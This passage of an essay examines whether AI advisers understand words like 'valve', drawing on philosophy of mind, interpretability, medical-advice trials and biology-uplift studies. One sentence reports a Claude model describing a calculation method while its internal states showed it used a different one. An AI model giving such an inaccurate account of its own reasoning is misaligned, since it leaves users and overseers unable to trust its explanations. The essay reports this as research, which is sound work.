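where k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round a given circle. The correct answer gets the highest possible score, 1, on every circle. For 55 + 71, circles with k = 1 and k = 40 would give these scores:

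| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.390 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.911 |
| 78 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.108 |

With the first circle alone, 14 fits almost as well as 13. The second circle rules out 14 but barely separates 13 from 78. Together they pick out 13, although 16 is still close. The network itself used five circles. It switched from memorising sums to using this compact rule only when training also penalised large parameters, which favoured one rule over thousands of memorised sums.

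A pocket calculator also follows a compact rule that works for sums it has never met, and nobody says it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the network found its rule by itself, but that is a difference in history, and it is odd to think that a calculator would understand addition if it had learned its rule. It seems better to say that a rule connected to nothing else amounts to very little understanding, and that understanding grows as a system connects the rule to more things. The adviser, for example, connects "valve" with pressure, leaks, washers, flooded kitchens and the price of a plumber.

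Beckmann and Queloz warn that large models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When one Claude model added 36 and 59, some mechanisms estimated that the total was about 92 while others worked out that it ended in 5. The Othello network seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler methods were enough. Researchers also found a mechanism for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the sentences were could outweigh it. People use shortcuts too, but according to Beckmann and Queloz, people can notice a shortcut and override it with a simpler and more general account, which models do much less.

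On this view, whether the adviser understands "Turn the valve clockwise" is a question for research. Researchers could look for a state inside the adviser that becomes active for "shut-off valve", "stopcock" and the French "robinet d'arrêt". They could also look for a state that records whether the owner has closed the valve, reverse it, and see whether the adviser starts warning about a flood. If it did, the adviser would be connecting the facts about this kitchen and not just reciting a manual. The adviser could pass both tests without ever having touched a valve, so someone who thinks understanding requires pointing could accept the results and still reply that the adviser lacks the most important connection, the one to the valve.

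### Does understanding need experience?

When Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, he said that understanding depended on the causal powers of the brain. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he tied it to consciousness. He compares the sentences "I am thirsty" and "My lawn is thirsty". The first reports a real mental state. The second means only that the lawn behaves in some ways as if it were thirsty, and Searle insists that as-if thirst is not a kind of thirst. He would put the adviser's understanding with the lawn's thirst. His argument goes roughly like this:

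1. People always think of a thing under some aspect. Wanting water, for example, is different from wanting H₂O, even though water is H₂O.
2. Facts about behaviour or about the workings of the brain cannot fully settle which aspect someone has in mind.
3. Only conscious experience can settle it.
4. Therefore a state can be a real thought only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

In Searle's view, people still understand plumbing while they are asleep, because what they know can become conscious when they wake. But he thinks a system that could never be conscious would understand nothing.

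Premise 2 is doubtful. If a thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry is offered a bottle labelled "water" and another labelled "H₂O", he takes the first. If he later learns that they contain the same stuff, he stops ignoring the second. What he infers and does shows which aspect he has in mind. Searle could reply that it never shows this completely, but it isn't clear that experience does either, since wanting water and wanting H₂O may feel exactly alike.

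Other philosophers separate the two questions because understanding and experience seem able to vary independently. A newborn baby presumably has vivid experiences but understands almost nothing. In some experiments, a word appears too briefly for people to report seeing it, but they then recognise a word with a related meaning more quickly. The first word's meaning has registered without their being aware of it. Searle could answer that they would have been aware of it if the word had stayed on the screen longer. So these cases don't refute him, but they make it harder to see what experience contributes to grasping a meaning on a particular occasion.

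Even if Searle is right, nobody can tell from conversation whether an AI system is conscious. People have written a lot about their experiences, and a model that has learned from their writing can produce similar reports whether or not it has experiences. His view also doesn't support the claim that understanding requires pointing, since a conscious being that could not move might understand perfectly well.

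### Defining a word and misapplying it

A more practical approach is to look for inconsistencies in behaviour that understanding would prevent. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) does this using an argument about exams. An exam contains only a few of the questions that an examiner could ask about a subject. It works on people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong, and every haiku wrong in the same way.

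Mancoridis and colleagues put this more exactly. An interpretation f of a concept says, for each possible example or definition, whether it is right. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F_h,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*,

and S contains no more questions than it needs. In other words, a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. A model might have an interpretation outside F_h. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

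They used the ability to define a concept as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example, and 40 percent of the time both when writing an example under constraints and when editing one. (The paper gives 0.55 for judging examples because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a line that didn't rhyme. When asked about the two line endings, it said that they did not rhyme.

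In another test, nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept and then judged their own work in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Three models that work through a problem before answering scored 0.16, 0.04 and 0.03.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never gave the test to people. That omission is serious because the researchers' argument depends on what people would do. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people misapply a simple "if" rule to four cards, though they could easily say what "if" means. Many see their mistake when someone points it out, much as GPT-4o did with its rhyme.

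Some of the errors may also have little to do with the concepts. In game theory, a model often had to produce an example of the concept and also a table of payoffs in which no number appeared twice. Two models failed every one of these tasks. In psychology, the correct answer was the majority opinion of three experts on a post from an online forum. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 9 percent of the time when judging game theory examples, where the answers are definite, and about 41 percent of the time with those posts.

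All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of late 2026. But similar failures still occur. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked three models to work out the laws of an invented world where force equals mass times velocity, so a cart stops as soon as nobody pushes it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. In both failures, Claude stated the rules correctly but then dropped or distorted one when rewriting them for use.

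*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a larger gap in how models reason about other people. A model may say that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, yet predict that she will complain instead of paying for it. On one set of stories, a Llama model was right about what people knew 99.4 percent of the time, but right about what followed from it only 27.5 percent of the time. On another set, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points. Changing how the models approached the questions closed part of the gap, which suggests that they had some ability they weren't using.

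*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't show why a model misapplies a concept it has defined correctly. The right mechanism may be missing, idle, misapplied, or working correctly but overridden by another. In people, the abilities to do something, explain it and spot mistakes in it tend to go together, and the principles in someone's explanation normally guide what they do. These abilities are less closely linked in models, and so are explanation and action. In one case the paper mentions, Claude described a sound method for a calculation, but an examination of its internal states showed that it had used a different one.

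Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore combined a test with an examination of the models' internal workings. They gave open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 1,600 puzzles about coloured grids, written out as text. Each puzzle has three worked examples of a hidden rule, such as "recolour whatever is inside the box", and ten new grids to apply it to. The most accurate model got 63.5 percent of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24 percent of the puzzles. The most accurate model evidently grasped the rule well in some puzzles and poorly or not at all in others, because a model that got each grid right with a probability of 63.5 percent, independently of the others, would complete only about 1 percent of the puzzles.

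Puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as moving or recolouring, produced similar states inside the models even when the puzzles looked quite different. The similarity was much weaker for puzzles that shared a spatial idea, such as "inside and outside". So the models had formed some general categories, but not mainly the ones the puzzles were designed to test.

These tests concern only how words connect with other words, numbers and rules. A model that defines slant rhyme and then misjudges one has a gap in its inferential competence, but this is no evidence that it needed contact with things, since rhymes, payoffs and invented laws of physics are all available in text. The same method could be used more directly to show that the adviser doesn't understand "clockwise". The owner might mention that this valve has a left-hand thread and closes the other way. A system that had only memorised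 a phrase would repeat "clockwise", whereas one that had connected the word with the mechanism would change its advice.

### Proving theorems

Late in 2026 AI systems proved or disproved major mathematical conjectures. It is hard to imagine better evidence of inferential competence. The proofs were new, so the systems can't have copied them from their training text, and Block's machine could have printed them only if its programmers had already found them. A proof fails if any essential step fails, so a fluent but confused argument gets no credit. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a program can check every line, so judging whether it is correct doesn't depend on whether it impresses anybody.

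If a proof has 100 steps and there are 10 possible moves at each one, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for the systems to simply try things until something works. To find the right sequence, a system has to be very good at telling promising moves from hopeless ones, which is a large part of what people mean when they say that a mathematician understands a problem. But a mathematician can usually also explain why a theorem is true and which other problems the idea might help with, and a correct proof doesn't guarantee that the system can do either.

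These results still can't show whether a system needs contact with valves to understand "valve". The German mathematician David Hilbert reportedly said that one should be able to replace "points, lines and planes" in geometry with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". He meant that a proof relies only on how the axioms relate these things to each other. If tables, chairs and beer mugs were related in the same way, every theorem would be true of them too. A system can therefore prove any theorem without knowing which things are the points, because in pure mathematics there is no further fact about which things they are.

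If you swap left and right throughout a proof in ordinary geometry, the result is another valid proof, but if you swap them throughout the adviser's plumbing instructions, the owner will open the valve instead of closing it. As with the compass words, the relations between words don't determine which direction the instructions are about. So someone can consistently accept that AI systems understand mathematics and deny that they understand plumbing.

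Mathematics challenges the broad claim that nobody can understand anything without contact with the world. Most leading AI systems have learned from pictures as well as text, though it is hard to see what photographs would add to a proof. Nanda's network is a clearer case because it was trained only on sums. Defenders of the broad claim have to say either that such systems don't understand even the mathematics they get right, or that mathematics is an exception. The second reply is more plausible, and it limits the requirement of contact to words for things one could in principle encounter.

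### What does "as if" claim?

A lawn that only behaves as if it were thirsty differs from a thirsty person in ways anyone can check. It doesn't look for water, and it can't mistake gin for water. People who say that the adviser only behaves as if it understood should also be able to say what it lacks.

Defenders of the pointing requirement can name a test that distinguishes understanding from behaving as if one understands, since the text-only adviser can't pick out the valve from five fittings on a table. Their opponents accept that the adviser fails this test but deny that the failure is a lack of understanding, and repeating the test won't settle that disagreement. "As if" is also misleading here, because the adviser doesn't behave as if it understood when it has to pick out the valve.

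People who suspect that the adviser is reciting memorised phrases are also making a testable claim. They should expect the adviser to fail with the left-hand thread, and researchers who look inside it to find no state that tracks whether the valve is open. If the adviser passes such tests, they should change their minds. Searle's followers have no such test. If the adviser has no experiences, it lacks something real, but nobody can currently detect the difference.

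Suppose someone accepts that the adviser handles every odd valve it hears about, that its internal states track the state of the kitchen, and that it finds the valve and closes it when given a camera and an arm. This person claims nothing about consciousness but still says that the adviser only behaves as if it understood. No observation could now count for or against this claim, so it has become a decision not to apply the word "understand" to machines.

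Trott proposes a useful check on such decisions: any condition for understanding must also hold for people. Many people remember which way to turn a valve by reciting "righty-tighty, lefty-loosey" but couldn't explain how a screw thread works. If relying on a memorised phrase ruled out understanding, they wouldn't understand the instruction either.

There can still be a good reason to hesitate before saying that an AI adviser "understands" valves. When a plumber explains clearly why the water has to be off, the owner can reasonably expect her to remember this when she takes the tap apart, because people who can explain a step usually also remember to do it. The tests of 2025 and 2026 suggest that this expectation is less safe with a language model. The word "understands" may be correct by Dennett's standard, or by Beckmann and Queloz's, and still lead the owner to expect too much. It is more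 informative to say what the adviser can and can't do with the word "valve".

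## How good is advice from a system that cannot see or touch the situation?

The adviser's instructions stopped the leak partly because the owner's kitchen was ordinary. The valve was under the sink, the tap had a washer, and she could tell which nut to undo. Even an adviser that knew everything about plumbing could fail in a less ordinary kitchen, because it would have only her description and would depend on her to do the work.

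### From the tap to the adviser and back

Information can be lost at every step of the exchange. The owner looks at the tap and describes it, the adviser answers, and the owner works out what the answer means, acts on it, and reports what happened.

| Step | What happens | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Description | She writes "This one is dripping." | The adviser can't see which tap she means. She doesn't mention that it has a single lever, because she doesn't know that such taps usually have no washer. |
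| Answer | The adviser explains how to replace a washer. | It assumes the older kind of tap instead of asking. |
| Reading | She looks for "the nut beneath the handle". | There are two nuts, and she chooses the wrong one. |
| Action | She tightens it until it is "snug". | She has never felt how tight that is, and she cracks the fitting. |
| Report | She writes "Still dripping." | She doesn't say that the water now comes from somewhere else. |

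The ambiguity of "this one" is the easiest problem to fix. A plumber standing beside her would know which tap she meant, and so would an adviser that accepts photographs, if she circled the tap in one. The missing fact about the lever is harder to obtain, because she didn't realise it mattered. A photograph might happen to show it, and a good question would lead her to mention it.

Neither would tell her how tight "snug" is. A plumber knows how a nut feels just before it is too tight, but can't describe the feeling well enough for a beginner to recognise it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had such skills in mind when he wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. They were all experts, but he found none who had got one working from written accounts alone. The laboratories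 that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. Some knowledge is hard to pass on in writing even when writer and reader both have plenty of experience with equipment.

If each of the first four steps goes right nine times out of ten, the repair succeeds only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent of the time. The owner's report matters because it allows another attempt. This raises the success rate to 1 − 0.34² ≈ 88 percent if the first failure does no damage, the owner reports it accurately, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the first attempt does damage, such as cracking a fitting, the 88 percent figure no longer applies.

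### Making sure the other person has understood

In "Grounding in Communication" (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people prevent such losses. In communicative grounding, a speaker and listener continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose. If a plumber says "Close the valve" and the owner asks "The one with the red handle?", the instruction becomes part of their common ground, the things they both take each other to know, only when the plumber says yes. An instruction that could flood the kitchen if misunderstood needs more checking than a remark about the weather.

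Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their combined effort low. It is often easier to begin with a short, incomplete description and let the other person ask for the rest than to think of everything in advance. "My tap is dripping" is therefore a sensible first message to a plumber, who will ask what kind of tap it is, but a poor one if the adviser answers straight away without asking anything.

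How much effort checking takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compared media by features such as whether people can see or hear each other and whether they can reread what was said. The table applies some of these features to the tap example.

| | Plumber in the kitchen | Plumber on the telephone | Text-only adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see what the owner is looking at | Yes | No | No |
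| Can hear her hesitate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can interrupt her while she works | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves instructions she can reread | No | No | Yes |

The plumber on the telephone has handled hundreds of valves, but she can't see or touch this one. Experiments with people show how much that matters. In 1996 Robert Kraut, Mark Miller and Jane Siegel had people repair a bicycle, some of them with help from an expert elsewhere. Those who had help worked faster and more accurately. Adding video to the sound changed how the pairs talked but didn't make the repairs more successful. In 2004 Clark and Meredyth Krych had one person instruct another in building Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the instructor couldn't see the work, and they made many more errors when the instructions were recorded and the builder couldn't reply.

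These experiments suggest that an expert who can't see the work mainly loses time, as long as they can talk with the person doing it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) also reports mixed effects from adding a camera. In simulated emergencies, remote doctors guided ambulance crews through smart glasses. Communication broke down less often than by radio, but calls took longer than by telephone, and doctors sometimes missed things that were outside the camera's view.

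When AI advice fails, a useful test is whether a human expert limited to the same messages would have failed too. If so, the failure came from the limits of communicating through those messages. If not, the adviser is at fault, but not necessarily because it lacks a body, since the expert may have asked better questions.

### Ten illnesses on paper

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process of getting medical advice except acting on it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that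 they were the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses in each group.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often, in percent, at least one relevant condition came up at each stage and how often the course of action was right.

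| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Condition: model given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Condition: model talking with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Condition: participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Action: model given the full scenario | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Action: participant's final answer | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

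The control group did no worse than the people using models at choosing a course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they had the doctors' description, but only 69 percent of the time when they relied on a participant's. When the models did mention a relevant condition, participants left it out of their own answers at least half the time.

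The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, as Clark and Brennan's account would predict. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held information back to test the model.

Participants also had trouble interpreting the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance. A doctor would usually tell a patient which possibility was the most worrying.

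These results can't show that an adviser needs to see or touch the patient, because the illnesses existed only as written descriptions. The models did well when they read the same descriptions that participants were given.

The text channel cannot explain all the failures either. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, using the same advisers and the same kind of written conversation. The simulated patients probably knew more medicine than most people, but their results show that written conversation could have conveyed more than it did with the human participants. Some mistakes were clearly the advisers' own. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one model response recommended lying down in a dark room, while the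 other correctly recommended emergency care. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time on average.

The study had no group that consulted a doctor by text, which would have been the most useful comparison. A good doctor would presumably have asked for the missing symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading a referral letter and questioning the patient, before any examination or tests. Their diagnosis matched the one finally accepted in 66 of 80 cases. These doctors met the patients in person and had a letter from another doctor, but the result still suggests that a skilled questioner can get most of the information needed for a diagnosis through words.

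The user's own knowledge also helps. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those using a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. The students knew much more than the public about which details matter and which suggestions make sense, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because their cases also differed.

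### Have newer medical advisers done better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. This is typical of randomised trials. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. GPT-4o was also 21 months old when Bean and colleagues published their trial. Studies published sooner after a model's release usually have weaker designs, and their results are mixed.

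Some newer systems are designed to help people describe their situation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Two versions of a system that took people through set steps before a doctor's appointment produced more comprehensive conversations than a chatbot with minimal instructions. People who used them were also more likely to feel prepared, though that does not show they got a better diagnosis. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), doctors thought that patients with access to a chatbot described their symptoms more clearly, but those patients were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

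In another study, which *Live Well News* reported in October 2026, a Google chatbot questioned 98 real patients about their medical histories. The doctors watching never had to stop a conversation for safety, although they corrected or added to as many as six. If 3 percent of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 98. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot did better or worse than a nurse questioning patients by text.

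Other results point to faults in the advice itself. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8 percent of cases that people could safely treat at home. The emergencies were written cases, so no patient had left out the crucial symptom. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the form of the test contributes to such failures. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models in simulated conversations stuck too closely to the first complaint and failed to take into account evidence they received later, a fault that giving them more information wouldn't fix.

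The most worrying result comes from real use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined people's conversations in four countries of the Global South. Between a third and half of the conversations about symptoms or care contained high-risk answers, compared with about a tenth of those about general health information. In all four countries, the rate rose with each main generation of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The study did not assign people to models at random, so users may have brought more serious problems to the newer ones. Such answers are also hard to judge from a transcript, because the same advice may be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. Still, the result does not support the hope that better models had already solved the problem.

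### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Medical advice often ends with a decision to see a doctor, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested advice about work that people had to do with their hands. The team wanted to know whether models could help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone might misuse. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The judges didn't know who had used a model.

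Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent). These results are consistent with the models reducing the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

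The intermediate results look better for the models. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems likely, though the trial didn't establish one.

The participants' preferences suggest that the models may have lacked something that comes from handling equipment. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. A video can show how quickly to move or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text. Over the weeks, people with models also came to think less of the models' help, while people without them came to think that models would have helped more.

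But the results for particular tasks suggest otherwise. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, even though that requires careful handling and a trained eye. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. That difference could be due to chance, but it was larger among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The models did worst on a task that required them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials. They often gave wrong sequences and materials, and although people with models submitted their first requests sooner, they were no more likely to ask for the right things. DNA sequences are text, and analysing them doesn't require a body. At least for that task, the wrong answers are a simpler explanation of the disappointing result than a lack of contact with the world.

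The limited information the models received may also have played a part, since 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. One member of the team, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such a trial measures the model and the user's skill with it together. It can't show whether a beginner failed because the model couldn't give the right answer or because the beginner didn't know what to ask. The volunteers who used Claude in Project Fetch gained more, but most of their work was programming, where the result of each attempt appears on the screen.

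The gap between knowing and doing also appears in other studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Four more leading models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial, and many have followed. No similar trial with the models of late 2026 seems to have appeared yet, so the small benefit found in 2025 may well underestimate what beginners could do with current models.

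### An adviser that watches

A camera could spare the user from having to describe everything. Cong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LabOS*, built a system around smart glasses that scientists wear in the laboratory. The glasses send video to a model every five to ten seconds. The model compares what the scientist is doing with the written instructions and displays the next step or a warning, so a scientist who picks up the wrong tube can be warned without having to notice the mistake and type a question.

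Junior scientists using the system reportedly carried out a difficult procedure on cells with an efficiency of more than 80 percent. In Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, Cong, who helped develop the system, says that after a week of training their results were identical to those of experts. But the paper doesn't give the number of junior scientists. It also doesn't compare them with others who had ordinary instruction, so a week's practice with good written instructions might have been enough.

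Cong and colleagues collected more than 200 videos of laboratory work and asked general-purpose models to find the mistakes. Experts gave the leading models only about 2 points out of 5. These models could see the work, so they either failed to recognise what the videos showed or lacked the knowledge to identify it as a mistake. A model that the team trained further on laboratory videos found more than 90 percent of the errors in a set of recordings it hadn't seen before, without ever having handled any equipment. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less extra training.

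### An adviser that gets results back

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 advised scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, on improving a standard procedure for copying DNA. The model proposed changes, the scientists tried them and uploaded the measurements, and the model used them to propose more changes. It never saw the laboratory, but the final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting material.

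That figure makes the feedback look more important than it was. For one part of the procedure, GPT-5 made proposals over five rounds, learning from the results each time, and the best improved efficiency by a factor of 2.6. For the other part, it made 13 proposals at once, without seeing any results. The scientists tested them all and kept the best, which improved efficiency by a factor of 36. Most of the gain therefore came from a suggestion that the scientists picked out by testing.

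The first tests measured each proposal only once, and several promising ones did less well when the scientists repeated them. The winning changes held up in three separate experiments. But OpenAI was testing its own model. It also didn't ask human experts to propose changes under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how much better GPT-5 was than a competent biologist would have been.

Even so, the study is good evidence that an adviser can help with physical work without seeing or touching it. The scientists' reports to GPT-5 were about as limited as the tap owner's, but they included what mattered. A count of successful copies is easy to report accurately, and the scientists already had the skills that are hard to put into words. When a robot did part of the work, the improved procedure still beat the standard one by a similar margin, but both produced about a tenth as many bacterial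 colonies as they did when people did the work. GPT-5's advice was useful partly because it didn't have to include everything the scientists already knew how to do.

### Giving an expert the same messages

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) comes closest to directly comparing AI models with an expert on the telephone. The institute wrote questions about failed experiments and gave them to models and to people with doctorates in relevant subjects. The experts scored 44 percent on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that included pictures a beginner might send, such as a photograph of a contaminated dish.

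The experts had years of experience handling laboratory equipment and the models had none, so if good advice required that experience, the experts should have outperformed the models. The result is limited because other models marked the troubleshooting answers and the institute wrote the questions itself. A real beginner might also have left out a fact the answer depended on, and the better adviser would then be the one who noticed the omission. The institute adds that in its own studies, beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern. The institute gives few details, and more determined people may both ask more questions and do better work.

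To find out whether poor results come from the adviser or from the limits of the communication channel, researchers would have to give some beginners a model and others a human expert, and have half of each group communicate by text and half by video. None of these studies did that. If the experts did much better than the model by text, researchers would next need to find out what the experts had asked. A plumber might ask whether the handle feels gritty because she has felt grit in a valve herself, but a model could learn to ask the same question from a repair manual.

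## Does it matter to the person advised whether the adviser understands?

The owner of the dripping tap wants the leak to stop. If the adviser's instructions are correct, she may not care whether the adviser understands them. People rely on thermometers and bus timetables every day without asking whether these understand anything.

### The teacher who doesn't believe her own lesson

Many philosophers have held that people can learn from a speaker only what the speaker knows. Graham and Bachman (2019) set out the reasoning in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*. If someone gains knowledge by being told something, that knowledge must have come from the speaker, so the speaker must have had it. On this transmission view, the owner can't learn from the adviser which way her valve closes unless the adviser knows.

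The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher who believes that the theory of evolution is false. Her job requires her to teach it, so she reads good textbooks and gives an accurate lesson. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved from earlier species, because knowing something requires believing it, but her pupils seem to know it after her lesson. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words, not the speaker's beliefs.

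*Learning from Words* (Zimmerman 2008), a review of Lackey's book, gives the conditions: the words must be reliable, safe and sensitive. Roughly, a statement is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the speaker would not have made it if it were false. "Turn the valve clockwise" is safe because few valves close the other way. It isn't sensitive, because the adviser would have said the same thing to an owner whose valve had a left-hand thread. A plumber on the telephone who didn't know about the thread would have said it too, so the fault lies in what the owner has told them, not in how well they understand it.

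According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some defenders of the transmission view reply that only the first speaker in a chain has to know. The biologists behind Stella's textbooks knew, and so did the plumbers whose writing the adviser learned from. Peter Graham answers with the case of a teacher like Stella who digs up a fossil herself and tells her class what once lived there, without believing it. AI has now produced similar real cases. When a system proves a new theorem and a program checks every line, the first person to read the result learns something that no human knew. Either the system knew the theorem was true, or people can gain knowledge from a source that lacks it.

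Stella's case doesn't quite show that the owner of the tap can learn from an adviser who doesn't understand. Stella doesn't believe the theory, but she understands it well enough to explain it. A closer comparison is a plumber's young son who reads her notes to the owner over the phone. The owner learns which way to turn the valve, although the boy doesn't know what a valve is. Some philosophers would call this hearsay rather than testimony, but the owner can still use it to stop the leak.

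The boy works much like an instrument. People learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it doesn't know the temperature. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that learning from a chatbot fits neither the model of reading an instrument nor the model of believing a speaker. A chatbot produces sentences rather than readings, and theories of testimony usually assume a human speaker.

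Another, more practical difference is that nobody understands a language model well enough to say in advance where it will fail. The makers of a mercury thermometer know why the mercury rises, so they also know that the thermometer will stop working at about −39 °C, when mercury freezes. Their understanding makes up for the thermometer's lack of it. With a language model, the owner has to rely on its record, which is most useful for taps like the ones it has already helped to fix.

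### A valve without a handle

Suppose the owner reports that her valve has no handle, only a slot for a screwdriver. The boy is stuck because his mother's notes don't mention slots, but his mother could still help because she knows why the instruction works. This kind of valve contains a ball with a hole through it, and the slot usually lines up with the hole. A quarter turn puts the hole across the pipe and blocks the water. The angle of the slot therefore matters much more than whether the owner turns it clockwise.

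An adviser that understands why its advice works is therefore more useful to the owner than one that is only right about ordinary taps. She can't check in advance every way her kitchen might be unusual, so she needs some reason to expect good advice in cases nobody has tried.

Someone can work out what to do about the slot without having touched one, by learning from words how the ball and the hole are arranged and inferring the rest. GPT-4o's choice of a swimming cap to carry water and the models' success at diagnosing failed experiments on paper also suggest this. Contact probably matters more when people seldom describe the unusual feature, such as how a corroded slot feels just before the screwdriver ruins it.

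The owner cannot easily tell which kind of adviser she has. She would learn more by changing the case than by asking for an explanation, because models can misapply what they have explained correctly. For instance, she could ask what to do if the slot already lies across the pipe and water is still coming through.

### Answering when it doesn't know

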